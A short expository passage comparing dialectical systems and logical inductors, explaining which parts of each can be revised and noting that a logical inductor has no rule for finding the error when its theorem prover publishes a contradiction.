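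Dialectical systems and logical inductors fall between the two positions. A dialectical system can drop any axiom on its list, but not the rules it uses to find contradictions. An inductor's traders can be any efficient programs, including ones that use no logic, but the inductor has to treat each published theorem as settled. If the theorem prover published a contradiction, a human user would look for the mistake, but the inductor has no rule for doing so.
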